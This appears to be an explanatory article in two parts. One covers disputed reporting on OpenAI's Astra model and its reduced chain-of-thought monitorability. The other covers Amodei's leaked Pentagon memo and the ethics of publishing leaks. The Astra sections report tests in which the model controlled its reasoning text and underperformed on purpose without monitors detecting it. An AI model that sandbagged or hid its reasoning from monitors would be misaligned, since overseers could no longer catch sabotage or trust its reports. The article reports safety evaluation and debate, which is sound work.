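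Most of them worried less about Astra than about its successors. Greenblatt inferred from the article that OpenAI had kept the hidden reasoning limited, and feared that the company would expand it until almost all of a model's reasoning was hidden. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. Others feared that rival labs would copy the technique and use more of it.

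Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours after the story appeared. He blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to keep it from setting off a race among the labs towards models that nobody can monitor. He added that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

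This reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" and now welcomed the "great news" that the increase in hidden depth seemed to be minor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains why a looped model of this type has a limit. The model doesn't build up an ever-growing hidden memory over a whole task, and additional loops presumably stop helping after some point.

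Pachocki did not say what was confused about the reporting. As Hashim noted, Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and OpenAI answered a request for more detail by referring to the same post. His figure doesn't conflict with the article, which had already played down the effect on Astra. It better answers people who had concluded that Astra reasoned in "neuralese", a term for machine thought that never becomes readable text. OpenAI staff rejected that conclusion outright. Retellings of the article also added errors. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) described reports that OpenAI might have "purposely limited the visibility" into Astra's outputs, although the limited visibility had been reported as a side effect.

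The factor of two is also less informative than it looks. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers or loops. An ordinary model with more layers could also fit the ratio. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, points out that Pachocki did not say whether he was measuring depth for each token or for a whole answer. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later ones can use them. In some looped designs, an early pass over a new token can use the results of a late pass over the previous one. Hidden reasoning could then continue from token to token and grow with the length of the text, even with few loops per token.

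That post tested Astra on long chains of arithmetic with its written reasoning switched off. At a 50% success rate, Astra solved chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra still led by roughly a factor of three in versions of the test that blocked the most obvious ones. The test shows that Astra can do a lot without written reasoning, and that Pachocki's measure of depth is a poor guide to this ability. It can't show whether the cause is loops, stored results or better training.

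### What OpenAI's documents settle

OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the model's safeguards, on the same day as The Information's story. In it, the company promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring but mentioned neither the architecture nor any loss of monitorability. Two days later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The shorter *Safety overview* (2026) gave the same finding. Both documents confirm that Astra reveals less of its thinking and is harder to monitor, as The Information was first to report.

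OpenAI found that the decline came mostly from shorter chains of thought that left out evidence a monitor would need. Astra had also become much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. In one test, models had to follow odd rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of around a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose without being detected, Astra succeeded even against monitors designed to catch this.

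Other results were more reassuring. Astra could not hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and in a sabotage test it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had access to its reasoning as well as its actions. Even so, OpenAI's own account of the decline now makes it look more serious than Efrati did when he said the limitation was not necessarily significant for Astra.

The company's documents are less clear about whether Astra uses recurrent depth at all. The system card's section on data and training describes reinforcement learning but not the model's architecture. Kahn reported that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped transformers to keep the reasoning legible. That amounts to an acknowledgement, but Kahn was paraphrasing them. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading lab trained a large "recurrent (or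 otherwise unmonitorable)" model would be one of the darkest in AI, and that "this day is not today". That sounds like a denial, unless he meant only models with unlimited hidden reasoning. Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" on 9 September in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. The claim is unresolved but probably true, since OpenAI had good reason to deny it plainly if it were false.

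OpenAI does dispute the cause. In the system card, it says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement does not cover the shorter chains of thought, which account for most of the decline in monitorability under ordinary conditions. Korbak went further and attributed the whole decline to a jump in intelligence rather than "architecture changes". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* interpreted that phrase as almost certainly a reference to recurrent depth.

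On 6 September Pachocki gave the longer explanation he had promised. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning. He did not list architecture, but extra loops would also make a model more capable without written reasoning, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the cause is better pretraining or the change The Information reported.

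*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for general progress alone to explain, but accepts that recurrent depth is only one possible cause and that accidental training pressure on the chain of thought is another. OpenAI could separate the effects by training two models that differ only in whether they have loops, but outsiders cannot run that experiment. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, compared the dispute to arguing about listed companies' finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts, and called for independent experts to examine the labs' architectural decisions. Without such an examination, the claim that recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor remains unresolved.

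## The leaked Amodei memo and the case against publishing leaks

On 4 March 2026 The Information published a 1,600-word message that Dario Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei acknowledged the message within a day, whereas outsiders still can't confirm what The Information reported about Astra's design. The harder questions were whether his accusations were true and whether publishing them during negotiations did more harm than good.

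### The break with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, according to NDTV. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can strike a target without direct human oversight. The Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed "all lawful purposes". Shortly before the deadline, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the latest wording had made "virtually no progress" and would let the government disregard the safeguards at will.

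The deadline passed at 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. That day President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in military contracts. OpenAI, which had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, then announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

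### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei wrote his message to more than 2,000 employees within hours of these announcements. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarises it in detail. He mainly criticised the "safety layer" of technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal, judging such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans, and that a user can often get past its refusals by misdescribing the data. He also gave little weight to the Pentagon's rule that a human must be involved in firing weapons, because Hegseth could change it on his own.

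Amodei also wrote that, at the end of Anthropic's own negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept the company's terms if it deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He wrote that the phrase exactly matched the scenario that worried Anthropic most, and the company refused.

Elsewhere in the memo, Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and added that Altman had.

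### The apology and the accusations

On 5 March, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the message in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that, six days later, it was out of date. He also wrote that Anthropic "did not leak this post nor direct anyone else to do so". An employee could still have leaked it without the company's knowledge, and nobody has publicly identified the source. Amodei apologised again in an interview with *The Economist*.

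The apology confirmed that the memo was genuine. Amodei did not withdraw any particular accusation or offer evidence for any of them. He was also writing under government pressure, and Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* treated the statement as grovelling. The apology is therefore a poor guide to whether he had changed his mind about OpenAI, and the accusations need other evidence.

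Amodei's criticism of the contract has the most support. On Monday 2 March, two days before the memo became public, OpenAI revised the deal. Altman wrote in a message that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The new terms restricted the use of commercially purchased data, such as phone location records. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to delete a phrase on a similar subject. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, said the revision significantly improved the terms on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

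None of this shows that Altman lied. He said OpenAI had been trying to "de-escalate things and avoid a much worse outcome", and the company maintained that its original agreement already identified domestic surveillance as illegal under existing law. Altman could have believed that and still signed a weak contract. Amodei had also accused him of making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said that week that OpenAI was working to get the risk label removed from Anthropic, which counts against Amodei's accusation.

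Altman did not answer the memo point by point, but on the day Amodei apologised, he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, read this as a veiled response to the memo's line about dictator-style praise. Critics who had sympathised with Anthropic objected to the memo's insults against OpenAI's staff, many of whom had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits.

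Amodei's account of the administration's motives is harder to test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund, which lends some support to Amodei's remark about donations but doesn't show that they affected the Pentagon's decision. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Even the August ruling, which largely favored Anthropic, doesn't establish that donations or praise would have spared the company. Amodei's claims that Altman lied and that the administration was punishing disloyalty both remain unresolved.

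### Did publication wreck a compromise?

The Information raised this possibility itself on the day it published the memo. In a column headlined *Anthropic CEO's Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, Martin Peers pointed to signs that Anthropic had been seeking a settlement. Amodei had told a Morgan Stanley conference the previous evening that "we're going to try our very best" to resolve the dispute, and Reuters had reported that investors were contacting the administration to calm things down. Peers thought Amodei's best hope might now be a full apology, at least for the remark about dictator-style praise.

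An email that later became an exhibit in the court case suggests that a deal really was near. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary handling the talks, sent it to Amodei on 4 March, shortly before the memo appeared. Although he had recently called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex", he wrote of the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, after the memo had come out, Michael posted that there was no active negotiation.

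Reed Albergotti, a former reporter at The Information who is now technology editor of the news site Semafor, gave the most direct account of the memo's effect. In *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) reported that the White House had been working on a way to de-escalate, but that the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. He cited unnamed "people familiar", and any officials among them had a reason to blame Amodei's words for a decision Anthropic was about to challenge in court.

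The dates also complicate this account. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, but days passed without a formal notice. S&P Global dates the formal designation to 3 March, the day before the leak, while Amodei wrote that Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. If the Pentagon made its decision on 3 March, the leak can't have caused it. Michael's email suggests that a quick reversal was possible, and the leak could still have ended that chance. The leak probably hurt the talks, but whether it caused the designation is unresolved.

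The damage was also smaller than it first appeared. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) described the meeting as a possible easing of tensions, but the court fight was still going on in October.

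### Whether The Information should have published it

The case against publication is easy to make from Amodei's apology. He had written the message for colleagues on what he called "a difficult day for the company", and he said that escalating the dispute was not in Anthropic's interest. The newsletter Newcomer called his comments on the administration "obviously true" but terribly timed. *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026) said that publication "appears to have derailed negotiations" just as the two sides seemed to be finding a way out.

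Most of the blame nevertheless fell on Amodei. Albergotti criticised him for making the situation worse with a memo that "would no doubt leak". A later article in The Information said that "an off-script memo" had derailed the talks, which leaves out the publication's own role. The memo had been on Anthropic's internal system for five days while negotiations continued. Any harm it did to the talks came after The Information made it public.

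Others found the memo valuable. Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, recommended reading it in full and noted its detail on why Amodei thought he couldn't reach a deal with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, saw a wider public interest. With little government regulation, she argued, AI safety depends heavily on a few companies restraining themselves and sometimes cooperating, for example by testing each other's models. Amodei's contempt for Altman made her doubt how much cooperation to expect.

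Goldman's argument is reasonable, but the feud was already public. Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and he and Amodei had refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit. The contract details are a better reason to publish. They concerned surveillance and weapons, few outsiders could have learned of them otherwise, and OpenAI's safeguards were still under negotiation on the day the memo appeared. If the editors had waited until the talks ended, readers would have learned of Amodei's objections too late to influence either contract.

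The Information could have published the contract details and left out the insults. That would have spared OpenAI's employees, but the story would probably still have hurt the negotiations. The remark about dictator-style praise was among the most inflammatory lines in the memo, but it was also part of Amodei's claim that the government was punishing a company for political disloyalty. It would have been hard to report that claim in any form without angering the White House. On balance, the case for publishing is stronger, but it rests on the substance of the dispute and gives little support to printing the insults.

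### Broader objections to leaks

Because sources choose what to reveal, even an authentic document can mislead. Heath (2026) wrote in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei often sends long essays to staff, but Heath could find only two that had leaked, this memo and one about seeking investors in the Middle East. Both were embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether the rest are similar, even when a leaked memo is published in full.

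A leak can also serve the company that wrote the document. In April 2026, a memo by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, leaked. In it she called Anthropic elitist and alleged that it had overstated its annualised revenue by billions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Rivals leak too, so reporters can partly correct for this by comparing their accounts.

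Readers can't ask an unnamed source how the source knows something or what the source left out. This matters less for a complete document, because its author can respond, as Amodei did. When a claim rests on one person's word, readers have to trust that an editor asked those questions.

Paywalls make checking harder, and free summaries are an incomplete substitute. The Decoder explained Amodei's technical argument at length, while Goldman quoted mainly his insults, so someone who read only her column could have taken the memo for little more than abuse. Subscriptions pay for the reporting, and the summaries would not exist without it. That justifies charging for the article, but it is a weaker reason to charge for a source document, which costs almost nothing to share once the story is out.

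The objection that leaks make companies more secretive has some merit. Albergotti traced Amodei's frankness to Anthropic's early days as a small research group, when Amodei shared his thoughts openly on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. If he now writes more cautiously, his staff lose a way to judge whether the company is keeping its promises. But leaks can also prompt companies to disclose more. OpenAI's chief scientist gave his first public figure for Astra's depth of computation only after The Information reported on the model's design.

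### How OpenAI has pursued leakers

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, "for allegedly leaking information". The reporters, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo, cited one person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was unclear what the men had leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on a safety team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman.

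Aschenbrenner later gave a different account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached human-level AI, and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he said, in a passage quoted by NDTV. He described such sharing as "totally normal at OpenAI at the time".

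He believed the more important cause was an earlier memo about the company's security, which he had shared with its board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the human resources department gave him an official warning for this. When OpenAI fired him months later, he said, it told him the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

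He confirms that OpenAI fired him and accused him of leaking, so The Information's claims about him are accurate. The word "allegedly" was important because he disputes that he did anything wrong. His account of the company's motives remains unresolved, and as a dismissed employee he has an interest in how the story looks. If he is right, OpenAI treated consulting outside researchers as a leak. A rule that broad could discourage even employees who never speak to journalists from seeking outside advice on safety.

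In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team also used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives the chatbot the text of each new article about OpenAI's internal affairs. The chatbot searches company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for the published information, then lists who had access to the files or channels containing it.

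The Information did not report that the tool had identified any leaker. A list of people with access to a document would be most useful when only a few employees had seen it. For a message like Amodei's, sent to more than 2,000 people, the list would include almost the whole company. To make such a tool effective, a lab would have to share sensitive information with fewer employees. Even if it caught no one, the tool could deter people, including those with a serious safety concern, from contacting reporters.
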